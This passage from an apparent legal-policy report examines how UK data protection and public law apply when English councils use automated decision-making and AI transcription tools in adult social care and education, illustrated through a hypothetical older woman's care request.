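The ICO also says that organisations should keep a record of how the person was involved. A log showing that an officer clicked "approve" doesn't show how she reached her decision. A useful record would state what she read, whether she agreed with the software and why. In an Austrian judgment that Shoosmiths describes, record-keeping was likewise among the factors that counted against a finding of solely automated processing, along with training in independent assessment, routine human scrutiny of results and discussing outcomes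 with the people concerned. The judgment doesn't bind UK courts, but these factors are a more practical guide than the word "meaningful".

### Why health data limits what councils can automate

Nearly every decision about care depends on health data. A council can't apply the Care Act's eligibility test to Margaret without information about her health, and EHC plans draw on advice from health staff. Article 22B restricts any significant, solely automated decision based "entirely or partly" on special category data, which includes health data, and the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) confirms that a small amount is enough. Deliberate inferences also count, so a council that set up its software to infer frailty from a request for a bath seat would be using health data even if the inference was wrong.

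A council may leave such a decision to software only in one of these circumstances:

- The person has given explicit consent to the use of all the personal data on which the decision is based.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and there is a reason of substantial public interest with a basis in law.
- A law requires or authorises the decision, and there is a reason of substantial public interest with a basis in law.

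Consent suits councils badly. Margaret's daughter filled in the form, so a tick from her would not show that Margaret had agreed. Consent must also be freely given, and the ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) advises public authorities to avoid relying on it, since a person who needs a service may feel unable to refuse. The contract route is no better, because a council that assesses someone under the Care Act is carrying out a statutory duty.

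That leaves authorisation by law, which the ICO interprets broadly. The statute does not have to mention automation. A council may be able to rely on a statutory power if automation is "the most reasonable and proportionate way" to achieve its purpose, and it should document why. The ICO's *When can we carry out this type of processing?*, written for the old law, referred to the most appropriate way, so the draft's wording is slightly stricter. This interpretation makes Article 22B much less restrictive than it first appears, because councils have statutory powers for most of what they do in social care.

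The council's reason of substantial public interest must then fall under one of 23 conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018. The ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* lists "health or social care" as a separate ground for using sensitive data. That is the natural ground for keeping a care file, but it does not satisfy Article 22B. One of the 23 conditions covers public bodies performing statutory functions, so a council could probably find one that applies, but it would still have to justify its use of the data under that condition.

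Necessity is likely to be the hardest to prove. Public authorities normally rely on their public tasks as the lawful basis for using personal data. The ICO says that this basis is not available for automated decisions if the authority can reasonably do the job in a less intrusive way, and that efficiency and consistency are not enough on their own to show necessity. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to read each of the 60 contacts that the software would close each day. Reading them all would take five hours a day, which is less than one full-time job, so a council would struggle to show that leaving them unread was necessary. Shoosmiths suggests that organisations using special category data consider whether it is safest to involve a person before the decision.

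A non-binding recital, used to interpret the UK GDPR, states that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern a child. According to Shoosmiths, regulators have not read this as an absolute ban, but they expect such decisions to be exceptional and in the child's best interests.

### The four safeguards

If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person affected information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply whether or not the decision uses health data. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains what each involves.

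Information means an explanation of the specific decision about the person concerned. In the ICO's view, repeating a privacy notice is not enough. The council should tell Margaret which factors contributed, whether it used profiling or data from another organisation, and, at the same time, how to challenge the result. The government's Explanatory Notes are less strict and allow either personalised notifications or general notices, as long as the information is clear and accessible. The ICO's approach is much more useful to Margaret. If the message said that the software had found no difficulty with washing or dressing, her daughter could see that the software had given little weight to the oven.

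Shoosmiths doubts that anyone can truly explain how some AI systems reach their results, and thinks the wider duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" may deter organisations from automating. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in a credit-scoring case that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. UK courts need not follow the ruling but may find it persuasive.

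Representations let the person give their side, including facts the system never had. The ICO expects organisations to consider the needs of the people affected. For example, a second online form might be a poor way for an 82-year-old to explain errors in the first.

Human intervention is a review, carried out on request after a decision has been made, by a person who can change the decision. It differs from human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made and, if it is meaningful, means the decision isn't solely automated. The reviewer should have training, authority and access to all the data that the system used, and the council should also require the reviewer to consider any new evidence from the person affected. Random checks do not provide this safeguard, because the person affected has to be able to start the review. The ICO adds that if reviewers regularly overturn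 decisions when people challenge them, the system may have a fault. A low number of successful challenges does not show that the system works properly, because it may only mean that few people complained.

Contesting a decision means challenging or appealing it, and the council must make clear how to do so. Someone who writes to complain may be using all three rights to respond in a single message. Shoosmiths, writing before the draft appeared, was unsure whether a council could comply with the law by rerunning the software with corrected data. The ICO insists on a human review that could change the result, which suggests that a rerun alone would not be enough.

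The council must act without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests. Even one month is a long time for Margaret to wait while her oven still works.

### The same form under four arrangements

The council could run the online form in several ways. The table applies if the software evaluates health data and closing a contact is a significant decision.

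| What happens before the family gets the message | Solely automated? | Article 22B restricts use of health data? | Four safeguards due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks at the contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An officer approves a batch of closures | Yes, on these facts | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody looks, but an officer reviews refusals on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An officer reads each form and can change the result | No | No | No |

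If no one reviews the case, the daughter presses "submit" at eleven at night and receives the closing message seconds later. The council needs a ground under Article 22B and all four safeguards in place before it switches the system on.

Batch approval is the arrangement most likely to mislead a council into thinking its decisions have meaningful human involvement. Suppose a qualified social worker opens a list of the day's 60 closures every afternoon. It shows names and scores, and she can untick anyone before pressing "approve all". She takes ten minutes, or ten seconds a person. She has the authority to change any result and can do so before the messages go out. But she has not read the forms, so she has neither assessed the decisions nor considered the data behind them. Neither the Act nor the draft sets a minimum time for a review. Two minutes a person might be enough if she read each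 form, but ten seconds without it can't be.

Under review after refusal, the software closes Margaret's contact and an officer looks at it again only if the family objects. However well the officer does this, she is providing the human intervention that the council owes because the original decision was solely automated. A council that cited its complaints process as proof of human involvement would be using one of its obligations for solely automated decisions to argue that those obligations don't apply.

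The legal result changes if the officer reviews the case fully. She reads the form before anything goes to the family, sees the sentence about the oven, rings the daughter and sends the case for assessment, with a note of her reasons. She would also have been meaningfully involved if she had read everything, agreed with the software and closed the contact, because the law requires only that she be in a real position to disagree.

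### Arguments for and against the 2025 reform

Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government as wanting a "more permissive framework". The government's best argument is that automated decisions can be faster and more consistent than human ones. The ICO accepts this, and notes that organisations can audit and improve the criteria that software applies. The argument has some force in social care, where practitioners who read the same case file often disagree. A defender of the reform could add that the old law encouraged organisations to put a person into the process just to escape the ban on solely automated decisions. Openly automated decisions, with an explanation and an appeal, might serve people better than a token human review.

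The financial case for replacing the old Article 22 is weaker than it sounds. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2023 estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions that algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Article 22 was still in force when the estimate was made, so the savings can't have depended on replacing it. The reform also hasn't removed much of the paperwork. In *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the law firm Slaughter and May expects organisations to need significant compliance analysis and documentation.

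Opponents of the reform can point to Shoosmiths' observation that the old ban gave organisations a reason to build a significant human element into their systems, and that this reason disappears where no special category data is involved. Human involvement then comes after the decision instead of before it, and getting a mistake corrected falls to the person it harms, who must notice the decision, understand it and complain. The people most likely to depend on a council are also those the ICO warns may be less able to do this: children, people with certain disabilities and people in financial difficulty.

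Public opinion is on the opponents' side. In a government survey cited in the impact assessment, 91 per cent of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human input. This general concern does not show that people would refuse instant automated approval for a grab rail, but it does suggest that councils should expect anger when automation goes wrong. Shoosmiths notes that the Dutch government fell in 2021 over the perceived discriminatory use of automated systems to detect benefits fraud.

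Article 22D lets ministers make regulations declaring that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. Ministers could use this power to decide whether batch approval counts. They can also add to the safeguards. The Explanatory Notes present these powers as a way to keep the law clear as technology changes. That is reasonable, but this flexibility makes the protection less secure than a definition in the Act would have made it.

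For social care and special educational needs, the reform has changed less than either side suggests. Most of these cases involve health data and so stay in the restricted group, where the conditions resemble the old ones. The new freedom matters more in other council services, for example if software decides from household records that someone is wrongly claiming a single-person council tax discount. In 2023 the ICO looked at councils' use of automation in benefits and housing and had no immediate concerns, largely because it found no decisions without human involvement. Shoosmiths warns that this will change if public bodies take up the new freedom. The government's AI Playbook for civil servants, last updated before the 2025 Act, advises caution about fully automated significant decisions and lists them among the uses to avoid.

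### The reviewer who takes a case outside the safeguards

A council that lets software close Margaret's contact must give her all four safeguards in Article 22C: it must explain the result, hear her side, give her a human review and let her challenge the decision. If an officer has a meaningful part in the same decision, the council owes Margaret none of these under Article 22C, even if the officer relied heavily on the software. Margaret therefore loses the safeguards in exchange for a human decision, which is fair if the officer reads the form carefully. If the officer barely reads it, Margaret may have neither the safeguards nor the benefit of a human decision.

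Sometimes the review is too superficial to meet the legal test. Margaret then has the rights, but the council doesn't tell her about them because it believes a person decided. This is a realistic risk. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Reed Smith's *ICO’s AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that the regulator often found human review to be inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied. These findings concern employers, but a council officer with 60 names on a list is in much the same position as a recruiter with 60 applicants.

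Organisations' descriptions of their own checking need careful reading for the same reason. In a government survey of AI adopters cited in the impact assessment, 84 per cent said they checked automated outputs, but only 67 per cent reported significant checking. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as decision support. This label does not determine whether a decision is solely automated in law, but it may discourage people from considering the question.

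An officer who meets all five criteria but still almost always agrees with the software is a harder case. She may agree because the software is usually right, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The two look the same from the outside, and Article 22A sets no rate of agreement at which her involvement stops being meaningful. The requirement to consider profiling helps a little, because the council must ask how much of the decision came from the score. EU case law on credit scoring also supports examining the score's influence. Shoosmiths takes from it the principle that organisations can't escape the rules by separating the technical work from a final "decision" that someone else takes. However, no UK court is bound to apply that reasoning to an officer using her own council's software.

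Margaret still has some protection when a person makes the decision. The officer has separate duties under public law. Where the council relies on its public tasks as the legal basis for using her data, Margaret can also object to that use, and the council must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Shoosmiths argues that an objection forces some human review, though this may cover the council's general practice rather than Margaret's case. To object, she would first need to know that software had been involved.

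The UK GDPR allows a council to offer the same explanation and review to everyone whose contact the software has sorted, whether software or a person made the final decision. The council would need to add little more than a few lines to its message, saying that software suggested closing the contact, which answers it relied on, and whom to ring for another opinion. Without this information, Margaret's daughter has no reason to ask whether anyone read what she wrote about the oven.

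## Public law duties when AI advises and an official decides

If an officer reads the daughter's online form properly before deciding, the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply, but public law still does. Public law sets rules for how public bodies may use their powers, and it covers every council decision about care or education, with or without AI. A person who thinks a council has broken these rules can ask the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session) for judicial review. The judge looks mainly at how the council reached its decision, not whether it was right. A council that loses usually has to decide again, and may lawfully reach the same result.

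Judges made most of these rules in cases that did not involve computers. In *AI in local decision-making*, an article for the law firm Browne Jacobson, Cordingley (2026) argues that AI does not change councils' duties but makes it harder for them to prove they complied. He adds that calling a tool "advisory" will rarely be enough.

### Who has authority to decide

A body can't delegate a decision Parliament has given it unless the law allows it to. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local dock labour board had let its port manager suspend dockers. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect because the board had no power to delegate its disciplinary role.

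English councils have wide powers to delegate to people. The Local Government Acts of 1972 and 2000 let them act through committees, cabinet members and officers. Section 79 of the Care Act lets them authorise an outside "person" to carry out most adult care functions, including assessments. Software does not fall into any of these categories. In a lecture to government lawyers, the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025, *AI and Public Law*) warned that a power to delegate to a human being does not necessarily cover an automated system. He thought this might not matter much where AI only helps an active human decision-maker.

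An officer with the authority to decide can still fail to use it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused to let a company dig gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the housing minister's decision. An officer who refuses a home visit whenever the falls model rates someone "low risk" gives the model the same role. As Sales notes, taking advice is lawful if the adviser does not dictate the result. The oversight he would expect from the official is close to the data protection test for meaningful involvement.

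### Rules without exceptions

An official with a discretion must also be willing to make exceptions, and refusing to do so is called "fettering" the discretion. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The government could give grants for industrial equipment but had a rule against paying for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the government's refusal to give it a grant for them. A department with many applications may adopt a rule if it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

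A council may use a cut-off score to rank its waiting list, but it may not tell staff to ignore everything else a family reports. For example, a family's concern about an oven is new information if the model has no field for cookers. A council can also create a rigid rule without writing it down, for instance by giving staff so much work that they only have time to accept the software's output. Consistency also has legal value, and Sales observes that courts increasingly accept policies that officials apply consistently, with exceptions for unusual cases.

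The rule against fettering discretion applies to choices such as how to meet Margaret's needs or when to visit her. Eligibility is different because the Care Act sets the conditions for it. An officer who refused support because Margaret's score was low would be answering the wrong question, even after carefully considering exceptions.

Overlooking a relevant fact is a far easier breach to prove than becoming dependent on a score. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, point out that the person affected can often see from the decision that an official has overlooked a relevant fact. Margaret's daughter could show that the reasons never mention the oven without proving why the officer missed it. Proving that staff have become dependent on a score takes data on how often they depart from it, which the council may not collect or publish.

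### Hearing the person affected

Fairness generally requires a public body to let people put their case before it decides against them. The Care Act also requires councils to involve the adult in the assessment, and the Children Act requires them to find out a child's wishes and feelings before deciding what services to provide. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), the Supreme Court explained that a hearing improves the decision and respects the person's dignity. A chatbot that interviewed Margaret might collect every fact and still fail to respect her dignity. Sales also sees value in being listened to by another human being.

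Summaries cause a less obvious problem, because decision-makers may know only what the summary contains. In *Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board* (1967), a board adopted the report of a committee that had held a hearing, but the report did not set out the evidence. The Privy Council held that the board had failed to hear the people affected, though an accurate summary of the evidence might have been enough. UK courts treat Privy Council rulings as persuasive. A funding panel that reads only an AI summary of Margaret's assessment is in the same position as the board. If the summary leaves out her wish to stay at home, the panel has not heard her on the point she cares about most.

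Home Office caseworkers already use AI summaries when deciding asylum cases. According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o summarises interview transcripts for caseworkers and can leave out facts relevant to their decisions. The immigration law site EIN reports that Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that the Home Office's use of this tool and another may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. The opinion is a legal argument published by a campaign group, not a ruling, but the arrangement it criticises closely resembles a council's use of AI summaries.

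Fairness also often requires officials to tell people the gist of what counts against them. If a low score is a reason for refusing Margaret help, she may need to know about it while she can still respond. If the council sent her the draft assessment before the panel met, she could respond to the score and correct the summary.

### Giving reasons

Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often impose one, and fairness sometimes does. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1994), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give life prisoners reasons for the minimum terms he set. Section 13 of the Care Act entitles Margaret to a written record of the eligibility decision and the reasons for it, so she does not need to rely on *Doody*. Councils must also give reasons for refusing an EHC plan. Under *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning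 case, reasons can be brief but must be intelligible and deal with the main points in dispute.

"The system rated your needs as low" would fail that test, because Margaret could not tell from it what the council concluded about the oven. The officer may be unable to explain much more if the supplier keeps the model's workings secret or nobody can understand them.

A language model creates the opposite problem, since it can write fluent reasons for any decision. Courts are wary of reasons that officials give after a challenge, because the officials may not have acted on them. Even reasons that software drafts before the decision letter goes out may have the same defect. If the officer refused support because of the score and the software then wrote about washing and dressing, the letter would mislead Margaret about why she was refused. Sales suggests that courts may have to be more accepting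 of later explanations where automated systems can't give reasons at the time, but should examine them carefully if the responsible official can't explain the result herself.

### Finding out the relevant facts

The duty to inquire comes from *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1977), which Huq (2026) describes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association. A newly elected council in Tameside wanted to keep grammar schools that its predecessor had agreed to replace with comprehensives. It had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to help. The education secretary decided the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the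 information he needed to answer it. The minister had never established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Later judgments limit the duty. In *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide how far to investigate. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because more inquiry would have been sensible. But context can raise the standard. In *Balajigari v Home Secretary* (2019), the Court of Appeal said that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant facts. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, reads a 2025 High Court judgment as imposing a heavier duty on the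 Home Secretary when she detains migrants who show signs of severe mental illness.

An AI output can lead an officer to stop inquiring too soon. If an AI search of Margaret's file misses a hospital report, the officer may believe they have read everything that matters. The output can also contain false information. The care rights organisation CASCAIDr, summarising research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, mentions transcription tools that invented suicidal thoughts. A court can overturn a decision that rests on a clear and important mistake of fact, whether a person or an AI tool made it.

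### What South Wales Police never checked

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in England, Scotland and Wales to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Section 75 of the Northern Ireland Act 1998 imposes a similar duty in Northern Ireland. The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2020), in which Ed Bridges challenged the police's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it.

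Bridges complained that the police had never found out whether their facial recognition software was biased, though he did not allege that it was. They did not know what faces the supplier had used to train it, and the supplier refused to release the details because they were commercially sensitive. An expert witness, Anil Jain, testified that facial recognition programs can be less accurate for some groups, and that nobody could rule this out here without knowing the make-up of the training data.

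The police relied on a review by one of their constables, who saw no sign of bias. Of 290 alerts, 208 were false, and 98.5 per cent of the false alerts were for people he classed as white north European. But these figures could not show whether the system was biased, because he did not know how many people of each group had walked past the cameras. The system had deleted their data almost at once. With invented totals of 60,000 white north Europeans and 300 other people, the 205 false alerts for the first group would be a rate of 0.34 per cent, and the three for the second would be a rate of 1 per cent, nearly three times as high.

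The Court of Appeal held that the police had not done all they reasonably could. It rejected the argument that human checking was enough, mainly because the duty concerns what a public body finds out in advance, and partly because people also make mistakes. Commercial secrecy might be understandable, but it did not excuse the police from a duty they could not delegate. The police were not excused by running the project as a pilot either, because the court thought that gathering the information was, if anything, more important before or during a pilot.

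All of this reasoning applies to a council that buys a transcription tool. CASCAIDr reports that such tools make errors, especially with accents and dialects, so a council has good reason to ask how the tool performs for people who speak English as a second language or whose speech has been affected by a stroke. It should ask before the pilot and keep checking afterwards. If the supplier won't answer, the council can test the tool itself or commission an independent test. The council does not discharge its duty by promising that social workers will correct the drafts.

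The duty requires only reasonable steps, and it governs the decision-making process, not the outcome. A council that investigated properly and found more errors for some accents could still buy the tool if it seriously considered that finding, although separate rules against discrimination would still apply.

### Huq's argument about knowledge of the system

Huq extends the duty to inquire, arguing that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is needed depends on the statute and on how heavily the authority relies on the tool.

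Huq's first premise is that the authority remains legally responsible when AI assists an official. This is secure because the care and education statutes place their duties on the council. His next premise, that the information needed for a decision can include information about a source, is more open to dispute. Managers routinely rely on occupational therapists' reports without asking about the therapists' error rates. But a therapist is trained and registered, and the manager can ask her what she meant. A falls model offers no comparable assurance unless someone has tested it. *Bridges* supports Huq by analogy, although it rests on a statute rather than on *Tameside*. Sales, a judge, has also suggested that a *Tameside*-style duty could include a reasonable examination of the risk of bias, but he said this in a lecture, which does not bind any court.

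The premise that matters most is that information about the system can become so central that a decision made without it is irrational. This depends on what the officer can check for herself:

| AI output | What the social worker can check | What she needs the council to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Draft note of a visit she made | Whether it matches what people said | Which kinds of error are common |
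| Six file notes picked from sixty | Whether those six are relevant | How often the search misses important notes |
| Falls score | Whether the facts entered are correct | How accurate it has been for people like Margaret, and what it ignores |

A social worker who remembers the visit can check a draft note against her memory, so she could decide rationally from it while knowing almost nothing about language models. She can't check a falls score that way. Huq's argument is therefore strong for scores and rankings that substantially influence a decision, but fairly weak for drafts that the person who made the visit has checked.

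She doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics for any of this, and the council can do the testing for her, but it probably has to tell her the results. In *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005), about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that ministers automatically know whatever their officials know. Officials can leave out a great deal, but they must pass on anything that the law requires the minister to consider. If the same reasoning applies inside a council, a validation report that stays with the data team would not help the officer who signs. It might help her to have a short note beside the score saying that the model performs poorly for people who live alone.

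Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the ordinary rationality test is demanding enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test can already require more inquiry when an authority relies more on AI. Because Huq's approach changes so little, it is easier for a court to adopt but offers Margaret less. Under the *Plantagenet* standard, a council with a thin pilot study might win because some reasonable authority could have found the study sufficient.

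### The judgments of 2025 and 2026

No UK judgment from 2025 or 2026 appears to concern a council's own use of AI in a social care or education decision. The Law Gazette reports two family cases in which someone other than a council used AI. In one, a person offering paid legal help used it to prepare a written argument containing four cases or propositions that were not real. In the other, a judge used it to simplify her judgment for parents with learning difficulties. *Decision making machines* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026) lists *R (Ayinde) v Haringey* (2025) among recent AI cases. That claim was against a council, but the false citations in the case came from the claimant's lawyers.

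Cases against central government are a closer comparison. *AI in the family courts*, by a family lawyer who writes as julia507, describes an asylum refusal that relied on a Home Office policy note on Morocco. A senior judge found that the note appeared never to have existed and that the refusal letter had the hallmarks of AI use. A council would make the same kind of mistake if it refused Margaret support under a policy paragraph that did not exist.

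A false reference does not always make a decision unlawful. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) reports that a child lost a challenge to the decision to continue their prosecution, even though the prosecution's record cited a nonexistent case. An AI search summary may have supplied the citation. The judges said the prosecutor's explanation of the error did not affect the outcome.

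New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026) reports that judges upheld police use of facial recognition as "in accordance with the law" because clear safeguards governed it. Bridges won on that point in 2020, as well as on the equality duty. The two are separate legal requirements, so the later ruling gives councils no reason to skip the checks on bias.

The shortage of council cases does not mean that councils are complying, because people can't challenge the use of a tool they don't know about, and a claim for judicial review must normally begin promptly and within three months. Public bodies have a duty of candour, so they must explain the relevant facts to the court, but whether the duty applies before a claim starts is disputed. Sales would prefer it to apply before then for automated decisions, and would have courts extend the deadline more readily. The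 Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has included public sector automated decision-making in its latest programme, according to Local Government Lawyer.

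## AI-written records and the practitioner's duty to check them

People who challenge a council's decision usually have to argue from its written record, which a transcription tool may have drafted. In a lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), a judge said that court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use these tools. Councils rely on practitioners to correct the drafts. Newcastle City Council, for example, treats a draft as finished only after the practitioner has reviewed it thoroughly. Practitioners can easily find some errors this way but will find others almost impossible to detect.

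### From a home visit to a case note

The tool with the most published evidence is Beam's Magic Notes. More than 100 councils were piloting it by autumn 2025, according to a research foundation's study, Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*

Suppose the social worker uses it at Margaret's house. She explains what it does, asks permission and puts a phone on the kitchen table. The recording goes to Beam's servers for transcription. She picks a template, a set of headings and instructions that the council has agreed with Beam. The language model then writes a case note or draft assessment to fit the template. She edits the draft and pastes it into Margaret's file. Beam later deletes the recording.

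Problems with AI transcription can start with poor audio. In a webinar transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said that recordings made in hospitals, or in large families where people shout over each other, tend to come out badly. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council, said at the same webinar that attaching a microphone to the phone had, for some reason, made things worse.

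Speech recognition also introduces errors, and it often gets names wrong. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for the Department for Education, notes that transcription copes poorly with strong accents, technical language and less common languages. One wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as when "I can't get in the bath" becomes "I can get in the bath". Software can also attribute words to the wrong speaker, a fault that New York University warns its researchers about. If Margaret's daughter says "I'm up half the night" and the transcript gives the line to Margaret, the assessment will wrongly record that Margaret sleeps badly and miss that her daughter, who cares for her, is exhausted.

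Invented text can enter at the same stage. According to Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE, quoted in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026), some tools use a language model to fill gaps left by poor audio or long silences. She says this makes both plausible text and fabrications more likely, so the suppliers have "integrated a hallucination risk as a design choice".

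The language model that writes the summary can change the meaning even when the transcript is accurate. Social workers told Bruff's team about notes that mentioned the weather or someone's pets when the important fact was that a child's parents were having intense arguments. One called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. The choice of template affects what the summary includes. Morgan says the general meeting template keeps remarks about the football, while the one for formal supervision removes them. His council also gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to imitate. But small talk can also be evidence, and a template that removes it could easily remove Margaret's remark that her daughter brings a hot lunch.

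Many drafts end with a list of actions. Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* tells residents that the tool produces this list from prompts agreed with the council. If the social worker wonders aloud whether a falls alarm might help, the list may include "refer for falls alarm", and Margaret could then wait for an alarm that nobody has agreed to provide.

The software receives only what people say aloud. According to a review of the AI note-takers that doctors use, reported in Health Tech World's *AI scribes used by doctors may miss vital body language cues* (2026), these tools may miss clinically important non-verbal signs. The same limit applies in Margaret's kitchen, where the recording would not capture a scorched pan on the hob unless someone mentioned it.

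A practitioner can check a draft against the transcript, the recording or her own memory. The transcript is the quickest to search, but it contains any speech recognition errors.

| Error in Margaret's draft | Can the transcript expose it? | Can the recording expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Can" written for "can't" | No | Yes |
| Daughter's words given to Margaret | Rarely | Yes |
| Text invented during speech recognition | No | Yes |
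| Text invented by the summarising model | Yes | Yes |
| Hot lunch left out of the summary | Yes | Yes |
| Scorched pan that nobody mentioned | No | No |

Beam has added links from each part of a summary to the matching transcript and audio. These should make checking much faster, but they don't show what the summary left out. Another feature flags required topics that a report has not covered. It might flag a draft that doesn't mention meals, but not one that mentions meals without saying who cooks them.

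### How often the drafts are wrong

Councils quote high accuracy figures. Beam reports 98 per cent for transcription, which Newcastle cites as a safeguard for people with strong accents or unusual speech. Kingston Council's pilot achieved over 96 per cent against a target of 85, according to the children's charity Coram (2025). Neither figure comes with an explanation of what counted as an error. If they measure the share of words that were correct, a 35-minute conversation of about 5,250 words (150 a minute) would have 105 wrong words at 98 per cent and 210 at 96 per cent. Most of those errors would be harmless. But accuracy could be much lower than average for some speakers, and transcription accuracy doesn't cover the summary, which is the part that colleagues read.

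The evidence on invention is better for speech recognition. *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, tested OpenAI's Whisper, which Newcastle's tool uses as a fallback. About 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38 per cent of these inventions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. Invention was more common for people whose speech has long pauses, which are typical of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper has changed since those tests, so the rate may no longer hold, but more frequent errors for people with such speech are a concern for adult social care.

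The University of Oxford is planning to compare notes written by GPs with notes from AI tools. The study would assess the finished notes rather than the transcripts, and the same design would suit social work just as well.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

The fullest account of how social workers use these tools is *Scribe and prejudice?*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed people in 17 English and Scottish councils between spring and autumn 2025 and sorted their answers into themes. Bruff reports 39 interviews in total, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, along with senior managers and technical experts. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) instead reports 39 social workers, plus senior staff.

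Most interviewees said that the tools saved them time, from two or three minutes here and there to half the time they spent producing documents. Some worked roughly nine to five for the first time in years and saw more of their families. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in the magazine of the professional association BASW, quotes one as saying, "I'm not turning my laptop on at the weekend." Neurodivergent staff found the job more manageable. Interviewees also felt more present in meetings, and one used the time she saved to message children about ordinary things such as their day at school.

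Even the enthusiasts had seen errors. In the most serious example, a draft described a person's suicidal thoughts although suicide had not come up in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Others found misspelt names or the names of the wrong people.

Interviewees accepted that checking was their job but differed widely on what it involved. Some spent about two minutes scanning a draft for glaring errors, then pasted it into the file. Others compared it line by line with their memory of the conversation and saved no time. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article by one of the institute's staff that shares the report's title, says checking took anywhere from minutes to hours. Nobody said that errors had got through in their own work, but some reported seeing possible AI errors in colleagues' records. Both can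 be true only if some social workers are missing errors without realising it, or if the researchers happened to interview the careful ones.

The rules on AI transcription tools were just as inconsistent. Some councils banned the tools from statutory work, while others were keen to use them for it. Some police forces did not allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute called councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Bruff was more sympathetic, saying that councils measured savings because they had bought the tools to cope with shortages of staff and money, and that many could not afford to measure anything else.

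The institute wants central government to extend its pilots of the note-taking tool Minute to more councils and to measure other effects as well as time. In the longer term, it recommends a What Works Centre for public sector AI to gather and share evidence on what the tools do. It asks councils to list their tools on the government's public register of algorithms and to work with regulators on standard guidance for statutory processes. According to Social Work Today, it also wants councils to define the outcomes they expect before they buy a tool.

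Interviews can reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought to count, but they can't show how common those errors are. The study interviewed practitioners, managers and experts, not the people the records described, and it did not compare records with recordings. Interviewees can only report mistakes that somebody noticed. A social worker caught the false reference to suicidal thoughts, which shows that checking can work but not how often it fails.

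### Time saved in Swindon and Somerset

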